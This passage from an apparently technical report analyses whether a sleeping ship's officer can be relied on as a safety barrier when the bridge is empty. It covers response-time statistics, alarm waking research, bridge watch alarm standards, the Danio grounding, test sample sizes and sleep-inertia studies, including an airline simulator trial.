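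The survey has serious limits, most of which Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge. The sample is small, with only 37 people answering every question, and all the times are recollections or estimates. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the times include the walk to the bridge. The question was about the time to reach it, but the discussion describes the answers as not accounting for the walk. For a safety case that relies on a sleeping operator, the biggest gap is that the survey does not separate masters who were asleep when called from those who were awake. Some of the calls surely came at night, but there is no way to tell how much longer those took.

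### Why the slow responses matter most

On average, the masters in the most stressful cases had five minutes to spare. This looks comfortable, but an average response does not save a ship on a night when the master is slow. A safety case has to estimate how often the required time will exceed the available time:

P(late) = P(required time > available time)

NRC uses this definition in a newer method for estimating human error, NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022). Both times vary, so the analyst considers every possible available time, multiplies its probability by the chance that the operator will need longer, and adds up the results. In mathematical form,

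P(late) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] a(t) dt

where F(t) is the probability that the operator has finished by time t, and a(t) is the probability density of the available time. The method deals separately with the chance that an operator who has enough time does the wrong thing. The chance that the master never wakes also needs its own term, because no required time describes someone who does not respond.

Response times are skewed towards long delays. An operator needs some minimum time to climb three flights of stairs, but there is no similar limit on how long the climb can take. According to the NRC, most control-room crews finish close to the median time, while a few take far longer, for reasons that depend on the situation as well as on training. Response times are usually described with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. An operator is then as likely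 to take more than twice the median time as less than half of it. The geometric standard deviation measures the spread. If it is 1.8, about two thirds of responses fall between the median divided by 1.8 and the median multiplied by 1.8.

Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that a lognormal distribution generally fits nuclear operators' times better than other distributions do. The right spread is less clear. For analysts who have only a single estimate of the required time, NRC offers a default in which the slowest 5% of responses take at least 1.6 times the median. NRC based this figure on work inside control rooms and warns that it may be too optimistic elsewhere. Chang found experiments in which the slowest 5% took at least six times the median. The spread was largest for actions that take less than about 20 minutes, and there are few data on work outside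 the control room. A master's response is short and starts in a cabin, so the narrow default would be hard to defend there.

Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability*, recommend starting with a basic distribution and adjusting it with research on whatever affects performance in the case at hand. The NRC's list of such factors includes fatigue and time of day, which both apply to an officer called at three in the morning.

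The steps can also be slow together, since someone who is exhausted or ill may well be slow at everything. Suppose that waking, reaching the bridge, understanding, deciding and acting take one minute each on average, with a standard deviation of one minute. The total averages five minutes whether or not the step times are related. Its standard deviation is about 2.2 minutes if they vary independently, because quick steps often offset slow ones, but five minutes if they rise and fall together. An analyst who times each step separately and assumes independence will therefore probably underestimate how often the response is very late.

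### A worked example

The ship has eight minutes to avoid the drifting fishing boat. This estimate first assumes that the master is awake and that the required time is lognormal, with a median of three minutes (close to the averages in the survey) and a geometric standard deviation of 1.8. The logarithm of 8/3 is 0.98 and the logarithm of 1.8 is 0.59, so eight minutes lies 1.67 standard deviations above the median. About 5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the master is late for about one call in 20, even though the average response takes only 3.6 minutes.

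Now suppose the master is asleep and waking adds a fixed five minutes. That leaves three of the eight minutes, which is the median response time when awake, so the master is late half the time. The average response time more than doubles, from 3.6 minutes to 8.6, while the chance of being late rises tenfold. The ship would need 13 minutes of warning to bring that chance back to 5%, and about 17 to bring it down to 1%.

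The result depends heavily on the assumed spread, as the table below shows. The median is three minutes throughout, plus five if the master is asleep.

| Slowest 5% take at least | Late with 8 minutes, awake | Late with 8 minutes, asleep | Late with 20 minutes, asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times the median (NRC's control-room default) | 0.02% | 50% | Almost never |
| 2.6 times the median (this example) | 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
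| 6 times the median (the widest spread Chang reports) | 18% | 50% | 7% |

Rødseth and colleagues suggest 20 minutes of warning for a sleeping crew. With that much warning, the master is late for three calls in 1,000 or seven in 100, depending on the spread of response times, which nobody seems to have measured for masters woken at sea. The nuclear experts' factor of two has the same weakness. Applied to the awake master, it gives six minutes. The master would take longer than that less than 1% of the time with the control-room spread, but 12% of the time with the spread in this example.

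Averaging response times across sleeping and waking masters can hide late responses. If the master is awake for half the calls and asleep for the other half, the average response takes about six minutes, which is within the eight-minute budget, yet the master is late for 27% of the calls. NRC advises against fitting a standard curve to people who fall into two distinct groups, and allows the analyst to enter the distribution point by point instead. For a ship, it would be simpler to analyze the calls made while the master is asleep separately, since the safety case permits the sleep and has to cover those calls.

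So far the available time has been exactly eight minutes, which is also unrealistic because some boats show up on radar at four miles and others at two. NRC warns that using a single value makes the chance of being late look too small. For the awake master, that chance rises from 5% to between 8% and 9% if the available time has a median of eight minutes but falls between 5.3 and 12 minutes in about two thirds of encounters. Chang still recommends fixed values for now because there is very little information about how available time varies in nuclear plants.

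That calculation treats the two times as independent, which they may not be. Heavy rain can hide a small boat from the radar until it is close, and can also make it harder for the master to find the boat after reaching the bridge. The master then needs more time when less is available. If the logarithms of the two times had a correlation of −0.5, which is moderately strong, the awake master would be late for about 13% of calls.

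## Whether the alarm wakes the person

The worked example assumed that the sleeping master always wakes. With 20 minutes of warning, the master was then late for only 0.3% of calls. If the master sleeps through one alarm in 50, the chance of failure rises to about 2.3%, nearly all of it from not waking. A longer warning would barely reduce that figure unless the extra minutes also gave the alarm more chances to wake the master.

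### What makes a sleeper hard to wake

A waking threshold is the quietest sound that wakes a sleeper. Researchers give it in dBA, which are decibels adjusted for human hearing. A conversation measures about 60 dBA and a vacuum cleaner about 75. Much of the evidence comes from research on smoke alarms, which Bruck and Ball (2007) reviewed in *Optimizing Emergency Awakening to Audible Smoke Alarms*.

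How loud a sound must be to wake someone varies most from person to person. In one study, people in their forties in the same stage of sleep woke to tones ranging from 39 to 121 dBA. Heavy sleepers also tend to sleep heavily every night and in every stage of sleep. Two ships with identical alarms could therefore have very different failure rates, depending on who is in the cabin.

Deep sleep occurs mainly in the first third of the night, and most studies find people hardest to wake then. The alarm may need to be only slightly louder, since one study of nine adults put the average difference at 6 dBA. Waking from deep sleep can also take much longer. When researchers played a 60 dBA alarm to 24 young adults, waking took 79 seconds from the deepest stage and 20 seconds or less from the others. The participants who slept through an alarm had all slept too little the night before because of exams.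 People who are short of sleep also spend more of the early night in deep sleep, so an officer who goes to bed after a long day in port is probably hardest to wake in the first few hours.

Older adults generally wake more easily than younger ones, but they lose their hearing for high-pitched sounds first, and most smoke alarms are high-pitched. Bruck and Ball cite an estimate that at least a quarter of people in their sixties would sleep through a high-pitched alarm in the hallway.

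Sleeping pills can make people much harder to wake. In one experiment, half of the adults who took triazolam slept through three one-minute alarms at 78 dBA, while everyone who took a placebo woke. Alcohol also makes people harder to wake. A safety case can include a ban on both, but it then relies on the crew to obey, and people who work irregular hours may be tempted to take something to help them sleep.

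The alarm also has to be loud enough at the pillow. Sound loses about 12 decibels between a corridor and a room with an open door, and typically another 15 if the door is closed. A 90-decibel alarm in the corridor would therefore reach a sleeper behind a closed door at about 63, well below the 75 dBA that several countries' fire standards specify at the pillow. Walls and doors block high-pitched sounds more than low ones. Background noise can also mask the alarm. In one study, a 55 dBA alarm woke all 30 young men in quiet bedrooms but only 70% when an air conditioner was running at 53 dBA. A ship's cabin has engine and ventilation noise all night, so the alarm should be inside the cabin, and someone should measure its loudness at the pillow while the ship is under way.

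### Low notes, high notes and shaking beds

Most smoke alarms emit a pure tone of about 3,000 hertz or more. The main alternative is a square wave with a base frequency of 520 hertz and higher overtones. Bruck and Ball describe an experiment with 12 young adults who considered themselves deep sleepers. When sober, they woke on average at 59 dBA to the square wave and at 72.5 dBA to a high-pitched alarm. A recorded female voice did as well as the square wave. The researchers had expected the voice to do best because it carries meaning, but the lower pitch seems to have mattered more.

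In *Waking effectiveness of alarms (auditory, visual and tactile) for the alcohol impaired*, Bruck, Thomas and Ball (2007) tested more signals on 32 people aged 18 to 26. The participants drank until their blood alcohol reached 0.05%, then went to bed. Once they were in the deepest stage of sleep, a signal began. Each signal lasted 30 seconds and was repeated at a higher strength after a pause, with sounds rising from 55 to 95 dBA. The table shows how many people woke by the time a sound reached 75 dBA or a shaker reached the strength at which it is sold.

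| Signal | Woke by the standard level | Slept through every level |
|---|---|---|
| 520 Hz square wave | 27 of 27 | 0 |
| 400 Hz square wave | 26 of 28 | 0 |
| 500 Hz pure tone | 24 of 28 | 1 |
| 3,100 Hz pure tone | 8 of 13 | 1 |
| Bed shaker | 18 of 28 | 7 |
| Pillow shaker | 11 of 19 | 6 |

Strobe lights were the least effective signal. Only six of 25 people woke at the lowest setting, which was brighter than the American standard requires, and eight slept through every setting. Most people who woke to any signal did so within ten seconds of its start. Bruck and colleagues therefore suggest that switching an alarm on and off every 10 to 15 seconds may work better than running it continuously.

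The study also recorded brain activity to distinguish waking up from responding. After the brain showed signs of waking, people typically took less than ten seconds to press a button beside the bed, but one took nearly three minutes. A test that judges waking by brain activity alone would miss that delay.

Operators on a noisy ship are likely to sleep in earplugs, which make an alarm harder to hear. Bruck and colleagues cite a study in which 16 students with normal hearing wore earplugs and slept on a bed shaker. The shaker woke them within a minute 92% of the time from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, but only 76% of the time from deep sleep. A shaker could supplement a loud cabin alarm, but these results do not support using one alone.

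The choice of sound matters much less when the sleeper is sober and the alarm is loud. In *Optimizing smoke alarm signals*, Smith, Kistamgari and Splaingard (2020) played four alarms, at 85 decibels at the pillow, to each of 150 adults aged 20 to 49 in deep sleep. The participants got up and left the room, as required, in 599 of 600 trials, typically within about ten seconds. In the remaining trial, a 47-year-old man slept through the high-pitched tone. Smith and colleagues consider the differences between the alarms too small to matter in a real fire. A low-pitched alarm still seems the better choice for a cabin, since it costs little and helps most when the officer is exhausted or has lost some hearing.

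### From volunteers to crew on call

One failure in 600 would be excellent for a ship, but Smith and colleagues' participants had normal hearing, took no medicine that affects sleep, had practiced the escape that evening, and knew an alarm would sound. Bruck and colleagues warn that even their results, from people who had been drinking, probably overestimate how many would wake at home. There seems to be no comparable experiment on trained crew who are on call.

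Crew have one advantage over an unsuspecting householder, which is that they know an alarm may sound. The sleeping brain still sorts sounds by importance, and people wake more readily to their own names than to other names. Bruck and Ball report a 1966 experiment in which telling people to respond to a particular sound raised the share who woke from the deepest sleep from 25% to 90%. In another study, researchers set up an alarm in family homes for five nights and told the parents that it would sound on two of those nights. The alarm was only 60 dBA at the pillow, but all 16 parents woke both times, within 32 seconds.

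An officer on call has a similar reason to listen for the alarm, and more training. But the parents had to stay ready for only five nights, and they had agreed to avoid alcohol and keep regular hours. An officer may have to stay ready for months while keeping irregular hours, when most earlier alarms have been for something unimportant.

Alarms for people with diabetes resemble those a sleeping operator might face, because they sound repeatedly at night and are often wrong. In *Response to nocturnal alarms using a real-time glucose sensor* (Buckingham, Block and colleagues, 2005), 20 children and teenagers with type 1 diabetes spent a night in a research center. Each wore a device that sounded an alarm when their blood sugar seemed too high or too low, and an infrared camera filmed how they responded. The children and teenagers woke to 29% of the alarms. Teenagers responded to 53%, children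 under 12 to 20% or less, and parents to 37%.

The alarms often came in clusters, and the participants woke at some point in 66% of the clusters. Repetition probably explains much of the improvement over single alarms, since three independent alarms that each had a 29% chance of waking someone would wake them 64% of the time. A cabin alarm should therefore continue until someone responds. But the participants woke to 40% of the night's first alarms and only 28% of later ones, so the chances of waking may not be fully independent.

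In 55% of the clusters, a reference measurement found nothing wrong with the child's blood sugar. The children woke in all 11 cases of confirmed low blood sugar, but 11 successes are compatible with a failure rate of more than 20%. The subjects were mostly children, who are harder to wake than adults, and they used an early device. The percentages therefore do not transfer to a ship's officer, although the effect of false alarms may. A December 2025 review, *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit*, describes it as understandable that patients and parents become less willing to respond at night, when repeated alarms disturb their sleep.

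### How the bridge watch alarm escalates

The watch alarm on ordinary ships calls other people if the officer on watch does not respond. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), the system waits between 3 and 12 minutes, as set by the master, for a sign that the officer is active. If there is none, a light flashes on the bridge, followed 15 seconds later by an alarm there. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds in the cabin of the master or a backup officer. If nobody responds within a further 90 seconds, an alarm calls other crew members who could take action. Larger ships may extend this last interval to 3 minutes to give the master time to reach the bridge.

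This sequence suits an officer who should be awake. On an empty bridge, the waiting period, the light and the first alarm would take up to 12 and a half minutes without alerting anyone. An alarm for an officer who is meant to be asleep has to sound in the cabin first, as soon as the equipment detects a problem. The IEC, which writes international standards for electrical equipment, still incorporates the 2002 text in its draft revision of the equipment standard (IEC, 2026).

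Calling a second person helps if the first does not wake. If the master and the chief officer each sleep through one alarm in 20, both would sleep through one in 400, if the failures are independent. They may not be, because the same port call can exhaust both officers. Waiting to call the second person also leaves less time to act. In the fishing boat example, the ship had eight minutes, so the chief officer would have six and a half if called 90 seconds after the master, and five if called three minutes after. IMO allows cargo ships to sound all the cabin alarms at once, which avoids the delay but means that every false alarm can wake several people.

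The watch alarm's reset buttons must be on the bridge, in places with a proper view outside, so an officer cannot silence it from a cabin half asleep and go back to bed. This feature is well worth copying. The power supply is a weaker point. The standard puts the system on the ship's main power and requires a battery only for the fault warning and an optional emergency call button, so a blackout could silence the cabin alarm. The standard also requires the cabin alarm to be loud enough "to wake sleeping persons", but it gives no decibel figure and requires no test on anyone asleep.

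Two accidents in Japan show how a ship can crash before the alarm sounds. JTSB, the country's transport accident investigator, describes a master who dozed off in his chair. A motion sensor mounted at the wrong angle picked up the movements of his body and legs, so the alarm stayed silent and his ship hit another. He had probably been less alert because he trusted the alarm to wake him. In the other case, a tanker's master dozed off and the ship ran onto a reef before the alarm's seven-minute waiting period ended. Its operator later shortened the period to three minutes. An empty bridge needs no motion sensor, but its cabin alarm would depend just as heavily on how well the equipment detects trouble.

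### Alarms that sound too often

How often an engine-room alarm may call a sleeping crew member varies widely between ships. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) analyzed more than 40 million logged events from 11 ships, chosen partly for their good safety performance. Five of the ships ran with unattended engine rooms. On three of these, no alarm sounded between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. on 6%, 9% and 17% of nights. On the other two, the figures were 62% and 70%. Before a ship is approved to run with an unattended engine room, it has to demonstrate this for only four to six hours.

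The 6% ship would wake its duty engineer on about 340 nights a year if each of those nights included a call after bedtime. The engineer would lose sleep, which makes waking harder, and would learn that most calls are routine. An empty bridge could have the same problem if its alarm were set to sound at every small uncertainty. An alarm that sounded less often would protect the officer's sleep, but at some point it would miss real dangers.

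Crews tune out alarms even when they are awake. During one night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, researchers counted 163 alarms on the bridge in under three hours, while the officers guessed there had been 50 to 70. On another voyage, officers acknowledged alarms so fast that the researchers could not tell whether 50 of them came from the radar or the electronic chart. In Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025), an officer on a departing cruise ship silenced 34 of 42 observed alarms as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical.

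Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that if a watchkeeper silences an engine-room alarm without formally acknowledging it, the alarm does not sound the next time the same reading crosses its limit. A tired engineer who mutes a nuisance alarm at midnight might therefore hear no alarm when the fault becomes serious at three.

Much of the alarm load comes from a few sources and is fairly easy to fix. Lloyd's Register reports that the ten most frequent alarms on each ship made up nearly 39% of the total on average. On one large cruise ship, work on the ten most frequent alarms cut the total by 21% in the first week. Before a safety case relies on an alarm to wake someone, the ship's operator should measure how often that alarm sounds at night and how often waking someone was necessary.

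### The Danio and the alarm nobody used

An alarm can also be off, as it was when the cargo ship Danio ran aground on the Farne Islands, off northeast England, at 3:30 a.m. in March 2013. The chief officer was asleep on a sofa on the bridge. He had probably fallen asleep in the first hour of a watch that began at 11 p.m., according to the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Danio* (2014). He had worked 17 hours on the day the ship reached its last port, two days before the grounding. The impact woke both him and the master, who was in bed.

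The ship had a modern, fully working watch alarm, but the crew kept it switched off and left the key in its control panel. Neither the master nor the chief officer could remember anyone ever using it. Both were on their first contract with the company, which had no written policy on the alarm. MAIB thinks the alarm would probably have woken the chief officer and that, if it had not, the one in the master's cabin could have woken the master.

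The ship's risk assessment, updated three months before the accident, listed the alarm and a lookout as protections against grounding, but the officers never posted a lookout. The company's internal audit found no deficiencies less than a month before the accident. Anyone who relied on those documents would have given credit to an alarm that provided no protection.

MAIB notes that in automatic mode, the alarm would have switched on with the autopilot. However, Lloyd's Register reports interim IMO guidance that crews should not use automatic mode, because it is not usable on a ship that complies with the main safety convention. For an empty bridge, a more reliable solution would be to prevent the automation from taking over until it has confirmed that the cabin alarm is on and working. Lehtovaara and Tervo propose that the officer test the alarms before leaving, but this relies on the officer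 to do it.

### How many tests a claim needs

Unannounced night tests would give the most direct evidence, if they time the officer until he or she presses the reset button on the bridge. The tests should include difficult conditions, such as the first hours of sleep after a busy port call, with the door closed and the engines running. They would also reveal an alarm that someone had switched off, which the Danio's audit did not.

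The number of tests depends on the failure rate that the safety case claims. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claim with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when p equals the claimed rate, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

which is roughly 3/p for small failure rates. A single failure along the way raises the number considerably.

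| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Time at one test a month, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | About 2.5 years |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | About 25 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 250 years |

By this standard, even the good laboratory results support only modest claims. The 27 successes out of 27 for the 520-hertz square wave are not quite enough to establish a failure rate below one in ten. Smith and colleagues' 150 successes out of 150 for a low-pitched alarm support a rate below about 2%, for people like their participants in similar conditions.

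Testing one officer every week instead of every month would produce evidence faster, but each test interrupts that officer's sleep and adds another call that is not a real emergency. Pooling results across a fleet is quicker, but it can hide a heavy sleeper. Suppose nine masters always wake and a tenth wakes half the time. The fleet's failure rate is 5%, which looks acceptable against a claimed rate of one in ten, but the rate on the tenth master's ship is 50%.

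Very heavy sleepers are easy to find, because a master who wakes half the time has only about a 3% chance of passing five tests in a row. Testing every officer a few times, and again after a change of cabin or alarm, could screen out the worst cases, and pooling the results would give a larger sample. Real alarms can also count as tests if the system logs when the alarm sounded, whether the officer was in bed and when someone reset it on the bridge. Ships with unattended engine rooms could start collecting these records now, since some of them have an alarm on most nights of the year.

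## How well people perform just after waking

A master who reaches the bridge minutes after waking will probably have sleep inertia, the temporary grogginess and impaired thinking that follow sleep. It is usually worst in the first few minutes, which is when the master has to find the fishing boat and choose which way to turn. The estimates for the fishing boat do not account for this impairment.

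*Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023), written for the European research project on eMCO, reviewed 70 studies of the subject. Nearly all took place in laboratories, and 66 used healthy adults rather than people from jobs where waking quickly matters. Only one included a flight simulation task, which began 25 minutes after waking, when the participants had apparently recovered. The review is therefore much better evidence of how people perform after waking in a sleep laboratory than after waking to an emergency.

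### What sleep inertia impairs

Researchers usually measure sleep inertia with short tests, such as pressing a button when a signal appears or adding two-digit numbers. The impairment can be large. In one experiment, people did worse at addition immediately after eight hours in bed than they did later, after 26 hours awake.

Few studies have tested people on anything like an operator's job. In one that did, participants woke during the night and had to make decisions in a simulated wildfire. For the first three minutes they performed about 50% below their best. Most of the impairment had gone after 20 minutes, but they were still below their best when the test ended at 30 minutes.

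The most worrying result for a ship's master comes from a planning exercise for junior officers in the military reserve. They had 15 minutes to plan a response to a surprise attack, and halfway through, the situation changed so that they needed a new plan. One group slept for three hours and started at 3:06 a.m., six minutes after waking. The other slept for seven and a half hours and started at 8:36 a.m., more than an hour after waking. Eight of the ten officers in the first group failed the exercise, compared with three of ten in the second. Four in the first group could not cope with the change at all, while everyone in the second group could.

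The officers woken at night did as well as the others at recognizing threats and preparing an operation, which they had practiced often. They did worse at picking out the relevant information and using what they had. If this carries over to ships, a groggy master might manage a practiced response, such as slowing down, but struggle when the other vessel does something unexpected. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference between the groups was due to sleep inertia, because the woken officers had also slept less and worked at a worse time of night.

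Sleep inertia seems to reduce people's speed more than their accuracy. Of the 21 studies that compared the two, 12 showed a larger effect on speed, eight a similar effect on both, and one a larger effect on accuracy. Some people may be slowing down to avoid errors, which is sensible if they have time. It is unclear whether sleep inertia affects simple or complicated tasks more.

People are also poor judges of their own condition just after waking. Thirty studies measured both how sleepy people felt and how well they performed, and in 23 of them the two did not match. In nine, people performed worse after waking but did not report feeling sleepier or more tired. A master who reports feeling fine on reaching the bridge may therefore be wrong.

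### How long it lasts

In the eMCO project's final report, Rutten and colleagues advise allowing for impairment lasting "up to 35 minutes" after waking. The figure comes from the 2023 review, in which the impairment had gone by 35 minutes in 36 of the 45 studies that measured its duration.

In one study, people who woke at 4 a.m. from a 30-minute nap still had slower reactions 47 minutes later, when testing ended. Hospital interns who had slept for about two hours during a night on call reacted more slowly for about an hour after waking. The interns' situation is closest to that of a ship's officer, but the researchers tested each intern only once, so the results for different times after waking come from different people.

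Studies may also underestimate how long sleep inertia lasts, because most researchers treat it as over once they can no longer find a statistically significant difference from normal performance. An impairment can remain large enough to matter long after a small study stops detecting it.

Sleep inertia actually fades gradually. Some researchers describe it with an exponential curve:

I(t) = I₀ e^(−t/τ)

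where I₀ is the impairment on waking, t is the time since waking, and τ is the time constant, the time it takes for about 63% of the impairment to disappear. One team estimated a time constant of 18 minutes for a memory test, and another 70 minutes for addition. After 35 minutes, about 14% of the original impairment would remain on the first estimate and 61% on the second. A safety case that treats the operator as useless for 35 minutes and fully capable afterward is a simplification in both directions.

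Pilots already follow a similar rule for controlled rest, a short, planned nap that one pilot takes during the cruise while the other flies. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which Rutten and colleagues quote, limits the rest to 45 minutes. The pilot then gets 20 minutes to recover before taking control of the aircraft, with a briefing at the end of that time. An eMCO segment would last about three times as long as a controlled rest, so the resting pilot could sleep more deeply and would miss more of the flight.

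A pilot can take the 20 minutes to recover because another pilot is awake. On the ship with the empty bridge, there isn't enough time to wait for the master to recover. At 15 knots the ship covers almost nine nautical miles in 35 minutes, but its radar detects the fishing boat at only three. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each would close 17.5 miles in that time. The safety case therefore can't treat a fully recovered master as a barrier against hitting the fishing boat. If it relies on a master who is still groggy, it has to specify what that person can be trusted to do.

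In most of their scenarios, Rutten and colleagues require the woken pilot to wait until sleep inertia has passed before resuming control. But they assume that if there is a fire, the pilot at the controls may immediately ask the woken pilot to help fight it.

### Deep sleep, lost sleep and the time of night

Waking from deep sleep seems to make sleep inertia worse. In a study of two-hour naps after long periods awake, how impaired people were afterward depended mainly on how much deep sleep they had got. This probably explains why naps of up to 20 minutes cause little or no impairment in most studies, while naps of 30 minutes or more usually cause some.

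People also take longer to recover after waking if they were already short of sleep. In one experiment, people who slept eight hours in every 24 recovered within 10 to 20 minutes of waking. When the researchers restricted sleep to 5.6 hours, recovery took more than 70 minutes. It took longer because the impairment started out worse, not because it faded more slowly.

The exponential curve shows how much difference this can make. If an operator is fit for a task once the impairment falls to some level L, the wait is

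t = τ ln(I₀ / L)

Doubling the initial impairment adds τ ln 2 to the wait, whatever level the task requires. That is about 12 minutes if the time constant τ is 18 minutes, and about 49 minutes if τ is 70 minutes.

People who wake near the body clock's low point, at around 4 or 5 a.m., tend to be more impaired, and may even perform worse than if they had stayed up. When researchers compared people who had just napped with people who had stayed awake, the nappers performed worse in nine of ten studies at night and in five of 11 during the day or in the morning. The benefits of a nap usually come later, after sleep inertia has passed. An officer who sleeps while the bridge is empty may therefore perform better later in the morning than a tired colleague who stayed awake, but worse if woken at 4 a.m.

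One study found that some people consistently feel much groggier than others after waking, although it did not test their performance. Younger adults seem to be affected more than older ones, possibly because they get more deep sleep.

Several of these conditions also make people harder to wake, so on nights when an operator is slow to respond to the alarm, they will also tend to think slowly on the bridge.

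### What helps

Fischer and colleagues rated nine possible countermeasures for effectiveness, quality of evidence and practicality. Short naps and caffeine scored highest, closely followed by light. Nobody had tested any of them in an aircraft.

| Countermeasure | What researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter nap | 20 minutes or less, instead of 30 or more | Little or no impairment |
| Caffeine before sleep | 200 mg before a 30-minute nap ending at 4 a.m. | No measurable impairment, though people also slept less |
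| Caffeine gum after waking | 100 mg, chewed for about five minutes | Faster reactions than with a placebo at 12 and 18 minutes |
| Blue-enriched light after waking | Exposure after waking from deep sleep at night | Fewer lapses of attention, but no faster reactions |
| Noise after waking | 75 dBA after a one-hour nap at night | No impairment, in a single study |
| Exercise after waking | A 30-second cycling sprint after a two-hour nap | People felt less sleepy but performed no better |

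Limiting sleep to 20 minutes would defeat the purpose of an arrangement meant to give officers a proper night's rest. Caffeine gum is easy to keep beside the bed, but it would take effect too late for a master with eight minutes to avoid a boat. Lights that come on with the alarm would require no effort from the sleeper, but they would have to be in the cabin and corridor because bright light on the bridge would make it harder to see out at night.

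Given the result for exercise, a master who has run up three flights of stairs may feel wide awake but still think slowly. Emergency workers often say that adrenaline clears their heads, but two studies of stress found no such benefit. In one, people woke at 4 a.m. to an alarm, put on a firefighter's jacket and shoes, and hurried to the test room. They performed no differently from people whom staff had woken gently. However, neither group showed any impairment seven minutes after waking, which left little for stress to improve, and the stress was mild compared with a real emergency.

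### Waking up at the wheel

Driving simulators test more directly whether someone can take control straight after sleeping. Fischer and colleagues describe three studies by Wörle and colleagues, published in 2020 and 2021, in which people slept in a simulated automated car. The participants slept no more than four hours the night before and drove between 6 and 8 a.m. They had been asleep for 15 to 20 minutes and reached a stable but fairly light stage of sleep when they had to take over.

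In the first study, participants had 60 seconds to take over when, for example, construction vehicles were blocking their lane. All of them did so, but they reacted about three seconds more slowly on average than when they had been awake. In the second study, participants had only 15 seconds, and all of them again took over in time.

For the first three to five minutes of manual driving, the woken drivers' position in the lane varied by as much as 0.25 meters. In an earlier study in the same simulator, the position of drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% varied by 0.05 meters. The woken drivers also drove more slowly for the full ten minutes, perhaps to compensate.

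A designer who counted only whether drivers took over in time would report no failures. In the NRC's terms, the studies show that taking over is feasible, but not that it is reliable. The drivers also had some advantages over a ship's master, since they were already at the controls, had slept only briefly, and could see the problem through the windshield.

### An engine fire four minutes after waking

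The eMCO project tested airline pilots in an A320 simulator at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in Braunschweig (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*). The researchers had planned to test ten crews twice each, once with a sudden awakening and once without. After ten months of recruiting they had only five crews, partly because pilots were not paid for taking part and eMCO is a sensitive subject in aviation. Each crew therefore took part only once, either with the sudden awakening or without it.

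The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep. The simulated flight began at 6, and at 6:30 the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat while the captain flew alone. A pad of electrodes on the first officer's face recorded sleep.

After 67 minutes, air traffic control told three crews that their destination airport had closed, so each captain had to end the segment and wake the first officer. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire. Nobody had told the pilots that the segment might end early or that the experiment was about sleep inertia.

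The other two crews completed the planned two and a half hours. Each captain woke the first officer 20 minutes before the end. The crews faced the same airport closure and engine fire about 40 minutes after the end, when sleep inertia should have largely passed.

The sleep recorder failed for one of the three interrupted crews. The first officers in the other two had slept for 38 minutes on average and had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started. The table shows the average time from the fire warning to each step.

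| Step | First officer just woken (three crews) | First officer awake for an hour (two crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine to idle | 0.5 minutes | 0.9 minutes |
| Fire button pressed | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 | 2.3 |

Fischer and colleagues conclude that, in this scenario, sleep inertia did not affect how quickly the crews acted. The exception is the last step, clearing the warning, which took the interrupted crews almost four minutes longer on average, mainly because one of them needed 11 minutes. The researchers discount this difference because the step is not urgent and the crews had completed all the earlier steps on time. The first officer in the 11-minute crew gave his workload the highest rating on the scale, "losing track of the full picture".

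In one of the three interrupted crews, the first officer decided after being woken that he was not fit to act. The captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. He succeeded, but said afterward that it had taken more effort. This matters more for a safety case than the average times do, because the captain woke the first officer for help and got none. The crew's speed is also an incomplete measure, because a capable captain can mask the first officer's failure to contribute.

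Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. One suggested that in an emergency the pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem than the one who had just woken up. Another slowed down after the airport closed to give his first officer time to wake up properly. In a more urgent emergency, that delay could be dangerous.

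The test was also fairly easy. Both first officers with sleep data woke from the lightest stage of sleep, and after 7:30 in the morning rather than at the low point of the body clock. The airport closure gave them a few minutes' warning before the fire. But they had slept badly the night before, which usually makes sleep inertia worse.

### Why five crews cannot rule out an effect

A finding of "no difference" can mean that two groups are alike or that the experiment was too small to tell them apart. With three crews in one group and two in the other, a test that uses only the order of the crews' times cannot reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Five crews can be divided into a group of three and a group of two in ten ways, so even if all three interrupted crews had been slower than both of the others, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in ten. A test that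 also uses the size of the differences could reach the 5% level, but only if the gap between the groups were large compared with the variation within them, and five crews are too few to check the test's assumptions. Fischer and colleagues did no significance tests because they had so few crews.

The uncertainty is also large compared with the times. The interrupted crews released the second extinguisher 0.2 minutes later on average, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, of about 1.4 minutes faster to 1.8 minutes slower. The action took about two minutes, so the data are consistent with sleep inertia nearly doubling the time or doing no harm. If the true spread is close to the one in these five crews, detecting a 30-second delay with 80% probability would take about 20 crews in each group.

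The between-group design makes this worse because the effects of skill and sleep inertia are hard to separate when each group has different crews. Some pilots had flown the aircraft type for 750 hours and others for as many as 14,500, and a skilled crew might be quick whether or not someone had just woken up. The original plan was to compare each crew with itself, which would have removed most of these differences.

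The same caution applies to the first officer who declared himself unfit. He was one of three, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The experiment shows that a trained pilot can wake up and be unable to help, but it gives almost no information about how often this happens.

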